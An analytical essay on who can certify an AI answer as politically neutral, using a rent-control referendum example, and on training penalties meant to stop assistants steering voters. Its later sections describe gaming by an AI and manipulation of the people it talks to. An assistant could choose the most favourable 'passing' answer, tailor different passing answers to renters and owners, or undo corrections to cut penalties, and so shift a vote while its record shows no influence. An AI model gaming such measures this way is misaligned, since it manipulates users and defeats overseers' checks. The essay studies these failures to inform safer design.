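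An answer could also win approval by persuading people. The researchers record a participant's side before she reads the answer and her approval afterwards, so a one-sided answer that converted its opponents could win approval from both sides and count as neutral. Their results suggest that this was rare, because one-sided answers did poorly with opponents. Subtler persuasion is harder to rule out. One participant praised Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage with the words "I didn't think of it that way before". The comment suggests that the answer changed how this person saw the issue, and it counted in the answer's favour.

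A model that users see as less slanted could persuade them more with the same arguments, since warnings about a model's political bias can make it less persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested whether the prompts that reduced perceived slant also make a model more persuasive.

Studies that measure both neutrality and opinion change for the same answers are hard to find. The closest candidate is a 2026 preprint by Mernyk and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues. According to its title, a nonpartisan AI voter guide "is perceived as trustworthy and affects voting intentions". This finding is what one would expect if people can consider an answer fair and still change how they intend to vote because of it, although perceived trustworthiness is not the same as equal approval from opposing sides.

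A small addition to the approval study would make it a fuller test. Participants could state their position on the issue again after rating the answer, and another group could state theirs without reading one. The study had 29,736 readings of 1,600 answers, or about 19 per answer, too few to estimate the effect of a particular answer. But each of the eight kinds of answer had about 3,700 readings, enough to see whether the balanced answers, which both sides liked almost equally, also shifted the two sides' positions, and in which direction.

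## Who gets to certify that an answer is neutral?

Several texts can pass the same neutrality test, so a certifier, either a person or an organization, still has to choose which one counts as the zero point.

Suppose a city forbids assistants to move voters more than five points from a certified neutral answer on rent control. The certifier can choose between the two factual summaries, which leave support for the measure at 56 and 61. The plea for the measure leaves support at 64, and a mild case against it leaves support at 53. The rule would therefore forbid the plea and allow the mild case if the certifier chose the first summary, and do the reverse if the certifier chose the second.

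| Certified answer | Influence of the plea (64) | Influence of the mild case against (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary that leaves voters at 56 | +8, forbidden | −3, allowed |
| Summary that leaves voters at 61 | +3, allowed | −8, forbidden |

The voters and the texts are the same in both rows, but the certifier's choice determines which campaign may use an assistant to make its case. A campaign that gets its own text certified as neutral can also use it to persuade people without exceeding the limit.

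A good certifier would know enough about housing to spot an error, have nothing to gain from the result, be accountable for mistakes, and be able to settle disputes between the campaigns.

### The US government as a customer

Governments can set conditions on the AI systems they buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

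The administration justified the order by saying that ideology had already made models less accurate. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy.

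The order mostly requires developers to aim for neutrality. They may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Vendors can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), so a model with an openly declared slant might qualify. The order doesn't define a neutral answer to any question.

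But it names DEI as a dogma and doesn't name any dogma from the other side of politics. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) argues that the administration presents its own ideology as objectivity.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, and his memorandum, M-26-04, repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of vendors' own bias tests, such as those that use paired political prompts. The memorandum sets no pass mark and expires in December 2027 unless the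 budget office extends it.

Agencies have since written these terms into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procedures in May. The Defense Department has issued standard contract language, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Contractors have 15 business days to respond if the department sends them written notice of an answer that seems to break the principles. Officials may adapt the language to the risk and complexity of each purchase.

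In practice, the official who manages the contract makes the first judgement on a disputed answer. That official may know a lot about software purchasing but nothing about rent control. The official still has real power, because an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the system. The vendor can challenge the termination before a board of contract appeals or in court.

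Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. But the Brennan Center worries, according to The New Republic, that the standard is so vague that companies will feel constantly threatened and do more than the rules require to avoid a dispute over what they mean. Both could be right, since a company might easily meet the formal requirements and still tone down its answers on subjects that officials care about.

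### The US government as a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission goes further in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), because the policy would apply to what companies sell to the public. It rests on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The commission argues that people expect an AI system to be designed to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers it towards another goal deceives them. The company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that goal.

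The commission has some reason to think that hidden steering matters. According to The New Republic, the statement says consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time, a figure from Anthropic's research on its own users. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) also treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue, because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical decisions.

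The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on the policy, and the comment period closed on July 31. A later Mint report, *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026), still describes the policy as a proposal.

Critics point out that the Federal Trade Commission declined to judge neutrality in 2004, when it received a petition to investigate Fox News for its slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news itself. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) argues that the same is true of an AI company's claim to be objective. It also cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to decide how private speakers should balance the views they present.

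The commission gives a partial answer in a footnote that Szóka and colleagues quote. The commission admits that the exact line of bias may be hard to draw, but says that forcing a model to put one ideological objective above everything else crosses it. So extreme cases can still be clear. If a company promised neutrality while instructing its assistant to promote the tenants' campaign, investigators could prove the deception from the instructions, without needing a neutral answer for comparison.

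The proposal also covers companies that never promised neutrality, on the theory that they steered the model away from what users expect. That theory needs a baseline to compare the model against. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that there is no "unaltered" model for a company to return to. After its first training, a model predicts text but is a poor assistant, and developers must choose which kinds of answer to reward to make it useful. The commission would have to decide which of those choices count as steering.

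Smith's example, a hospital algorithm rather than a chatbot, shows how much depends on the choice of zero point. The algorithm assigned Black patients half the care it assigned to equally sick white patients, because it predicted costs and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Removing costs from the calculation eliminated the gap. That correction steered the algorithm in favour of one group if the zero point is the original output, but removed an error if the zero point is how sick people were.

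*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could break the law under the FTC's proposed policy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting such biases makes a system less accurate.

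The other weakness is a lack of independence. The New Republic notes that the statement mentions Elon Musk's company xAI only once, as an example of how firms advertise accuracy, even though xAI had once instructed its chatbot Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a future commission might also use the same reasoning to declare a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines deceptive.

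The three groups accept that the government may choose which models it buys for itself. It seems right to treat buying models differently from regulating them, because an agency's bad choice of reference answer affects its own staff, while a regulator's sets the zero point for every voter who uses a chatbot.

### A warning from the Netherlands

A regulator can criticise chatbots without certifying any answer as neutral. Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots and warned voters not to rely on them for voting advice. The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56 percent of cases, regardless of what the user had asked. The authority called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

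The Dutch data protection authority is more independent than an agency under a president's direction, because European law forbids governments to instruct data protection authorities. Its complaint about chatbots' voting advice was also easier to defend than a charge of ideological bias. If a voter's views match those of a small centrist party and the chatbot sends her to Geert Wilders, she has received bad advice regardless of what anyone thinks of him.

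But the authority still needed a standard for a good match, so it compared the chatbots with two online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. These tools compare people's responses to a fixed list of political statements with the parties' positions, and someone had to choose the statements. If the list had three statements on immigration and none on housing, a tenant who cared only about rents would get a poor match from a tool that the authority treated as reliable. The Dutch public has used such tools for years, which is a good reason to trust them more than a chatbot but isn't evidence that they don't influence voters.

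### What happened to the Fairness Doctrine

American broadcasting offers a precedent. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views on them. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* attributes the rule to the scarcity of frequencies, which meant the market couldn't guarantee that people would hear every relevant argument. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine for that reason in 1969, but in 1974 it refused to let Florida impose a right of reply on newspapers.

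Under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission let the stations it licensed choose how to present the other side and judged only whether they had acted reasonably. It didn't write neutral programmes or demand equal time. Critics argued that many stations still avoided controversial subjects, because covering one could oblige them to give opponents airtime. The doctrine also required stations to cover such subjects, but the commission very rarely enforced that requirement.

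Fairness complaints were also open to political abuse. Bill Ruder, who served in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used them to harass right-wing broadcasters, hoping to make their programmes too expensive to continue.

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that Americans now had many different news sources. Political talk radio grew quickly afterwards. This fits the claim that the doctrine had discouraged stations from airing controversy, but music was also moving to FM, which left AM stations needing something else to broadcast.

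A city that imposed fines for unbalanced AI answers could expect a similar result. The easiest way to avoid giving an unbalanced answer about rent control is to give none, which would again leave voters without an answer. To prevent that, the city would have to punish needless refusals as firmly as slant, which the broadcasting regulator failed to do with stations that stayed silent. The scarcity argument is weaker for AI because anyone can switch chatbots in a minute, though a few companies supply most of them.

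### Companies that grade themselves

A developer knows its model better than any outsider and can test it every day, but it also sells the answers. If the city limits influence to five points, a company whose assistant leaves voters at 64 has a reason to prefer the summary at 61 as the neutral baseline, because the assistant's measured influence would then be three points.

Free Systems gives two reasons to distrust the bias tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as graders. A model may be unable to detect a slant it shares, and models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. It adds that the public is unlikely to trust the results even if they are right. These objections also apply to the government's scheme, because an agency that asks a vendor to score its own model's bias relies on the same self-assessment.

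Publishing the method helps outsiders check a claim of neutrality. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a rival or a tenants' union can rerun the test with another grader or add questions that the company left out. The critic who reran the Washington Post's test could show how much the word limit had mattered only because the newspaper had disclosed its instructions. If a company must also publish its reference answer on rent control, landlords will object if it leaves out the fall in construction.

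Publication doesn't show what the company tried and discarded. The company might test ten accurate summaries, find that they leave voters anywhere from 52 to 61, and publish only the one at 61, yet every figure it reported would be true. Medical researchers address this problem by registering their plans before a trial, and a developer could similarly commit to a reference text before measuring its effect. A public test is also easier to train for, so a model might treat the published questions more evenly than others.

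The usual proposal is to rely on outside evaluators. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, proposes that independent, nonpartisan organisations routinely test models, though it concedes that neutrality has no universal definition. Free Systems proposes that outside bodies check whether companies are open about how they handle disputed questions, but not rule on the answers. It warns that experts could otherwise impose a single view of what counts as evidence. That limit is sensible for auditing companies, but someone must still choose the summary that serves as the neutral baseline.

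Even outsiders have ties to declare. The author of the Free Systems essay discloses paid work for Meta on unrelated matters.

### Panels of users

Panels avoid the developer's conflict of interest by asking people on both sides. Their main difficulty is the hostile media effect, which the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated in a 1985 study. They showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side and expected it to turn neutral viewers against its own. Each also recalled more unfavourable references to its own side than the other group did.

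If a panel certifies only texts in which neither side sees any slant, then, it may never certify one. Averaging the two sides' ratings looks like a way out. Suppose for the moment that an answer has a true lean d towards rent control. Supporters see it as less favourable to them than it is, by an amount s, and opponents see it as more favourable to supporters than it is, by an amount o. With equal numbers on each side, the panel's average rating is

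½[(d − s) + (d + o)] = d + (o − s)/2

If both distortions are ten points, they cancel and the average is correct. But if the tenants' campaign spends a year telling its supporters that chatbots work for landlords, and s rises to thirty, the average becomes d − 10. The panel then finds no slant in an answer that leans ten points towards the tenants, so the campaign has gained by complaining. The New Republic recalls that the Republican Party's chairman, Rich Bond, explained his party's attacks on the media in 1992 as an attempt to "work the refs", as sports coaches do in the hope of kinder decisions later.

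Real panels have agreed more than people's tendency to see neutral answers as slanted against their own side might suggest. In the survey that Free Systems describes, Republicans saw more left-wing slant in AI answers than Democrats did, as that tendency predicts. But Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, when they would have been expected to see a right-wing one. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they perceived no slant. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, liberals and conservatives liked the balanced answers almost equally. However, the tendency is strongest among people with strong commitments, and a referendum campaign would produce more of them than a representative sample includes.

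A panel is also a poor judge of fact. If tenants and landlords both believe that the exemption for new buildings is permanent, they may approve a summary that says so, even though the exemption lapses after five years.

### Open procedures

Wikipedia's editors debate wording on public discussion pages and seek consensus, with no appointed judge of neutrality. Its policy requires articles to represent "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" all the significant views that reliable sources have published. A view's share of an article depends on its prominence in those sources, not on how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors can ask other volunteers for opinions, and administrators can lock a page when people keep reversing each other's changes. An elected committee can discipline editors for their conduct, but it doesn't rule on what an article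 should say.

In November 2025 Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales objected to the site's article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. Wales called this a clear failure of neutrality and wanted the opening to say that various governments and organisations had applied or rejected the term. Many editors disagreed, saying that Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives weight to the best sources, that genocide scholars and human rights bodies largely supported the description, and that government denials shouldn't count equally.

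Both sides appealed to the same policy, which tells editors to follow reliable sources in proportion, but people who disagree about Gaza also tend to disagree about which sources are relevant. Wales's status gave him an audience but no power to impose his wording. That limit protects against capture by one person, but less well against capture by an organised group of patient editors.

Wikipedia's main advantage as a zero point is its public edit history. An auditor can cite the article on rent control as it stood at a given time, and anyone can see who had changed it and why. But the article may change later that day, so the auditor has to choose a version. As with the Wikipedia texts in the Yale experiment, a public history doesn't show that any version leaves readers' opinions unchanged.

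### Choosing between them

| Certifier | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency under elected leaders | Can hire it | Weak when those leaders have a stake | To courts and voters | Can end a contract or take a company to court |
| Independent regulator | Strong in its own field | Better protected by law | To courts | Can warn, and sometimes fine |
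| Developer | Strong on the model | Weak, since it sells the answers | To customers and the press | Only for its own product |
| Panel of users | Good on tone, poor on facts | Good unless campaigns coach it | Little for individual raters | Produces a score that the losing side can reject |
| Open procedure | Varies with volunteers and sources | No single owner, but groups can organise | Through a public record | Slow, and anyone can reopen the question |

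In an argument about rent control, the losing campaign has most reason to distrust the bodies best able to settle it. Dividing certification among several groups would help, because no one group would then control the zero point. Housing experts could check the summary's facts, a panel from both campaigns could rate its fairness, and an independent body could publish the text and its reasons before anyone measures its effect. But this arrangement would need a rule for cases where the experts call a sentence essential and the panel calls it slanted, and whoever writes that rule would have much of the certifier's power.

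There is surprisingly wide agreement that no neutral standard is available. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, published *AI Transparency*, in which Burtell and Mahmood say that political questions have "no objective benchmark" for measuring bias. They conclude that companies should disclose their design choices. Disclosure would help voters judge the source of an answer, whether or not anyone ever certified it as neutral.

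### If the rivals agreed

Suppose a federal agency, a developer, an independent regulator, a user panel and a group of Wikipedia editors all approved the same summary. Their agreement would be much better evidence of neutrality than one approval, provided they judged independently of one another. If each had a 30 percent chance of wrongly passing a slanted text, all five would do so about once in 400 times (0.3⁵). If the other four followed the agency, the probability would stay at 30 percent. A developer that fears losing a contract does not judge independently, and neither does a regulator that borrows the developer's test.

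Even five separate judges might all overlook the same view. For example, perhaps nobody asked the campaigners for public housing, who think rent control is too weak.

More importantly, the five would be agreeing that the text is fair, not on how it affects voters. They might well approve both the summary that leaves voters at 56 and the one that leaves them at 61. An auditor could then report a range instead of a single number. The plea, which leaves voters at 64, has between three and eight points of influence, so everyone who accepts either summary can agree that it pushed voters towards the measure. But an assistant's reply that leaves voters at 58 scores +2 against the first summary and −3 against the second, so the certifiers could approve both summaries and still not know which campaign the reply had helped.

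## Would a neutral-answer baseline stop an AI from steering people?

Developers can use a measure of influence to restrain an AI as well as to audit it. During training they score its answers, and they could subtract something from each score for the influence the answer had. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a penalty of this form for software agents that learn by trial and error:

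score = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for doing the job, d is the distance between what happened and a reference case, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Training favours answers with high scores, so the assistant learns to avoid what d measures and has no incentive to avoid anything else.

### Penalising every change of mind

The simplest rule uses the voter's opinion before the conversation as its reference, so it doesn't need a neutral answer. Under this rule, d is zero only if her opinion is the same afterward. Stray rejects this rule because a model trained on it would hide facts or lie to keep people from changing their minds.

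Suppose the voter who rates rent control at 50 has a letter from her landlord that correctly says the measure exempts her building. She asks the assistant whether this is true. If it confirms the exemption, her rating drops to 40 and d is ten. If it casts doubt on the letter, her rating stays at 50 and d is zero. The rule therefore rewards the misleading answer and counts it as no influence, although that answer leaves her rating ten points higher than it would be if she knew the truth. Developers could add a penalty for false statements, but the assistant might still keep her at 50 by making true remarks about other landlords' misleading letters.

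Stray takes the general problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's example, a robot whose only goal is to move a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers can't list everything it might break, so they might penalise any difference between the room's current and initial states. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive", because the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room.

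Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When the penalty used the starting state as its reference, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. This happened with two of the three distance measures. With the third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no effect on behaviour.

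### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive, "leaving only changes attributable to the agent's intervention". This works for the landlord's letter. Without the assistant, the voter would have believed the letter and dropped to 40, so the assistant gets no penalty for confirming the letter and a ten-point penalty for casting doubt on it.

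Comparing with inaction can produce a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another simulation, a vase will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every moment it stays intact counts as a departure from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an assistant could correct the voter's mistake in its first reply, moving her from 50 to 40, and then reduce later penalties by talking her back to 50.

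Krakovna and colleagues tested a remedy that compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the voter is at 40, the next comparison starts from 40, so the assistant gains nothing by undoing its correction. None of the agents with this stepwise baseline put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it counts each effect once and does not penalize inaction.

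But inaction isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill some coffee, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee while driving. Suppose likewise that a false leaflet would take the voter from 50 to 40 if the assistant stayed silent. An assistant that repeats the leaflet's claim and leaves her at 40 isn't penalized, while one that corrects the claim and keeps her at 50 is penalized for ten points of influence.

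For such cases, Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that designers already know to be safe, even if it isn't the best one. In a conversation, that policy could be to give a neutral answer.

### What a neutral-answer penalty misses

If the neutral answer reports the exemption and corrects the leaflet, the assistant can do both without a penalty, and it pays for keeping the voter ignorant. This is a clear improvement on forbidding all change. But the rule becomes much weaker when many answers pass as neutral and each of them counts as having no influence. The distance is then the gap between an answer and the nearest passing one:

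d(a) = min |E[Y | a] − E[Y | n]|, over all passing answers n

A passing answer is its own nearest neighbour, so its distance is always zero.

Suppose 49 percent of a city's voters would vote yes on rent control if they got no answer, and passing answers change this share by −3 to +3 points. Suppose also that users who favour rent control give the assistant slightly better ratings, which developers use as the reward. The highest-scoring passing answer is then the one that raises the yes vote by 3 points, to 52 percent. Making the penalty heavier doesn't help, because the penalty on a passing answer is β × 0, which is zero for any β.

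The assistant's record shows no influence, yet if every voter consults it, the measure passes with 52 percent. The shifts don't cancel across the city, because they all go the same way. If every voter instead consulted a rival assistant that always chose the answer at −3, its record would also show no influence, but the measure would get 46 percent.

An auditor could miss a shift of this size. An experiment needs about 4,400 voters in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

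The shift can also exceed three points if the assistant knows who it is talking to. Suppose half the voters rent and half own their homes, and two answers that pass the test affect renters and owners differently.

| What the assistant sends | Shift among renters | Shift among owners | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P to everyone | +9 | −3 | +3 |
| Answer Q to everyone | −3 | +9 | +3 |
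| P to renters and Q to owners | +9 | +9 | +9 |

Both answers pass a test that averages their effects over all voters. By choosing which answer each reader sees, the assistant shifts the city's voters by nine points and still incurs no penalty.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests that a model can steer people without saying anything false. Models instructed to persuade wrote roughly 67 more words on sponsored books than on others, and added caveats or warnings to the others far more often. Fabrication was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books. When the models had no persuasive goal, these differences almost disappeared.

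Everyday answers contain persuasive material too. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that appeals to logic and evidence were the models' most common persuasive techniques, and that models from different developers had different tendencies. An answer that relies on such appeals might easily pass a neutrality test. The formula predicts that a model would learn to exploit the range between −3 and +3, but neither of these results confirms that prediction.

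### Narrowing the assistant's choice

One remedy is to fix a single reference answer before training starts. If that answer leaves support at 49 percent, the answer at +3 has a distance of three and is now penalized. The certifier must still choose the reference answer, and writing it takes work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that designing a safe baseline from expert knowledge can be slow and isn't always feasible. Stray points out that a widely used assistant must answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw.

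A fixed text also goes out of date. If a court strikes down the exemption for new buildings a week before the vote, an assistant that reports the ruling is penalised for moving voters away from the views the old text would give them. The rule then discourages assistants from reporting news, as the no-change rule did. Developers can update the text, but each update gives the certifier another chance to favour a side.

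An easier option is to standardize the instructions for the neutral answer instead of its exact wording. In a survey experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a neutral condition in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet was instructed to present both sides. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not argue for either side elsewhere in the experiment, so no model that argued for a side also wrote the neutral answers it was compared against. However, the same instructions can still produce many different answers.

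Drawing at random from the passing answers takes the choice away from the assistant. If their effects are spread evenly around zero, the average shift is zero, although an individual reader may still get the text at +3. This lowers quality, since the assistant can no longer pick the clearest answer or the one that best fits the question. Whoever supplies the answers can also steer the average. With 90 texts at +3 and ten at −3, the average shift is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = +2.4 points.

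Developers could instead use the random draw only for comparison. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did something similar for systems that choose what people see online. They compared how users' preferences changed under such a system with how they would have changed if items had been picked at random. Their penalty combined this comparison with one based on users' initial preferences. They warn against simply maximising closeness to the initial preferences, since that would reward the system for keeping people from changing.

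The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users, with a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement. The penalty cut engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. But when they judged the same recommendations by the preferences users would have developed under random selection, the penalty raised the score from −1.09 to 4.57. The negative score means the original system had changed users' preferences so much that, without that change, they would on balance have disliked what it showed them.

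Random selection still influences people, though. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a different simulation, in which preferences drifted even under a random recommender because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. If most passing answers focus on rents and few mention construction, a random draw may likewise lead voters to care more about rents.

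An auditor can also report the range of effects among passing answers without choosing a zero point. The passing answers leave support at between 46 and 52 percent, so the range is six points wide whatever the zero point. An assistant could therefore change the vote by up to six points without breaking the rule, which is enough to decide this referendum.

Measuring the range for a single question would take 44,000 readers, 4,400 for each of ten passing answers. A range of averages also wouldn't show whether the assistant matches its answers to renters and owners. And publishing the range doesn't stop the assistant from choosing the answer at the top of it, unless the city also withholds approval when the range is too wide.

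### Removing the reason to steer

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the AI's incentive to change people's beliefs instead of penalising the change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately altering it. They give political beliefs as a possible example.

In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns one point. The short path earns ten, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

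Developers could score each of an assistant's replies by estimating how satisfied the voter would be with it if she held the opinion of rent control that a neutral answer would have left her with. The assistant would then get no extra reward for making her favour rent control more, even if people who favour it give better ratings.

To remove the incentive to steer people, the neutral answer doesn't have to be unique or free of influence, as it would to serve as a zero point. The incentive disappears whether the neutral answer leaves voters at 56 or 61, as long as the assistant's own reply can't affect that value. The choice of neutral answer still matters for estimating satisfaction realistically.

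The method removes the AI's motive to steer people but may leave much of the effect. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it on a simulated recommender, preferences still drifted, though more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. For the method to make an AI safe, the delicate part of the world must also be stable, meaning that it seldom changes for the worse unless someone is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But in the experiments on factual answers, people's beliefs shifted even when the AI was instructed only to inform, which gives some reason to doubt that stability.

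Conversations longer than one exchange also pose a practical difficulty, because experiments alone can't show what the voter's opinion would have been at each later step. Developers would need a simulated user or further assumptions about how opinions change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss the general problem of choosing a baseline in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write that to say an AI influenced someone, one must answer the question "relative to what?", and they use a policy of inaction as their baseline. They compare the full range of ways a person's preferences might develop with and without the AI, so shifts that cancel out on average still count as influence.

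In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. The first exposure loses the AI 100 points because Bob dislikes it, and each later one earns 100 points because he has become a believer. If the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment over more than two rounds, its best strategy is to make him a believer.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI, and every one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. An AI that judges every outcome by Bob's initial wishes protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it keeps him one even if he later has doubts. If his preferences must develop exactly as they would without the AI, the AI usually can't act at all. One objective they propose allows influence only if every version of the person would like the AI's conduct at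 least as much as inaction, but in Bob's case only inaction meets that condition.

These rules would be less cautious if they used a neutral answer as the reference instead of inaction, because the assistant could inform people at least as much as the neutral answer does. But a neutral reference would not determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change in a different story. If the AI were introducing Bob to classical music, his change of taste might look like education, even though every number stayed the same. Stray likewise thinks that whether a shift is acceptable depends on why it happened, and the reason can't be read from any measure of distance.

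A more radical proposal would keep the consequences of answers out of training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to estimate the probability that statements are true, given a fixed body of evidence. Developers never reward a prediction for what happens after people see it, so training does not directly favour predictions that steer people. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

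*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that users can ask such a system what would happen if nobody saw its output. The system could then forecast the referendum without being able to choose a self-fulfilling forecast, and a second copy of the system would check whether releasing the answer might do harm. But if a newspaper prints the forecast, it may still discourage the side predicted to lose from voting.

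This approach works better for forecasts than for advice. The system could estimate the chance that construction will decline under rent control, but a person or another program must decide which questions to ask it and which results to show the voter. Whoever makes those decisions then chooses among the neutral answers.

### Is a vote after a neutral answer wholly the voter's own?

The voter in the first example would vote yes after reading the factual summary but no if she got no answer. Her vote therefore depends partly on what someone chose to include in the summary, even though the assistant's influence counts as zero when the summary is the baseline.

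Whether the vote is her own depends on how she reached it. If she understood the summary, could have rejected it and acted on reasons she accepts, the vote is hers in the sense that matters for holding her responsible. The assistant's influence on her, however, depends on a comparison with some other case. A friend's lift to the polling station may also determine whether she votes at all, without making the vote any less hers. So the vote can still be hers when the assistant's influence is six points, and a score of zero doesn't show that she decided without outside influence.

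A zero score doesn't mean the assistant did nothing wrong, either. If a false leaflet would have changed a voter's choice anyway, an assistant that told her the same falsehood scores zero against the inaction baseline, even though it misled her.

Intention is easier to judge from incentives than from the score. Farquhar and colleagues treat an influence as intentional if the AI had an incentive to change something and did change it. By that standard, an assistant that learned to choose the answer at +3 because supporters of rent control give better ratings is steering voters on purpose, even though all its answers are neutral. An assistant that writes the same text without that incentive is not steering them on purpose, but its developer may still be at fault if the developer knew about the three-point shift and did nothing.

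It would be more informative to ask whether a vote would have been the same after a different neutral answer. Since support is 46 percent after one passing answer and 52 percent after another, at least six in every 100 voters would vote differently depending on which they read. No experiment can identify exactly who they are. They may all have good reasons for their votes, but if the assistant chose which answer they read, its choice determined how they voted.
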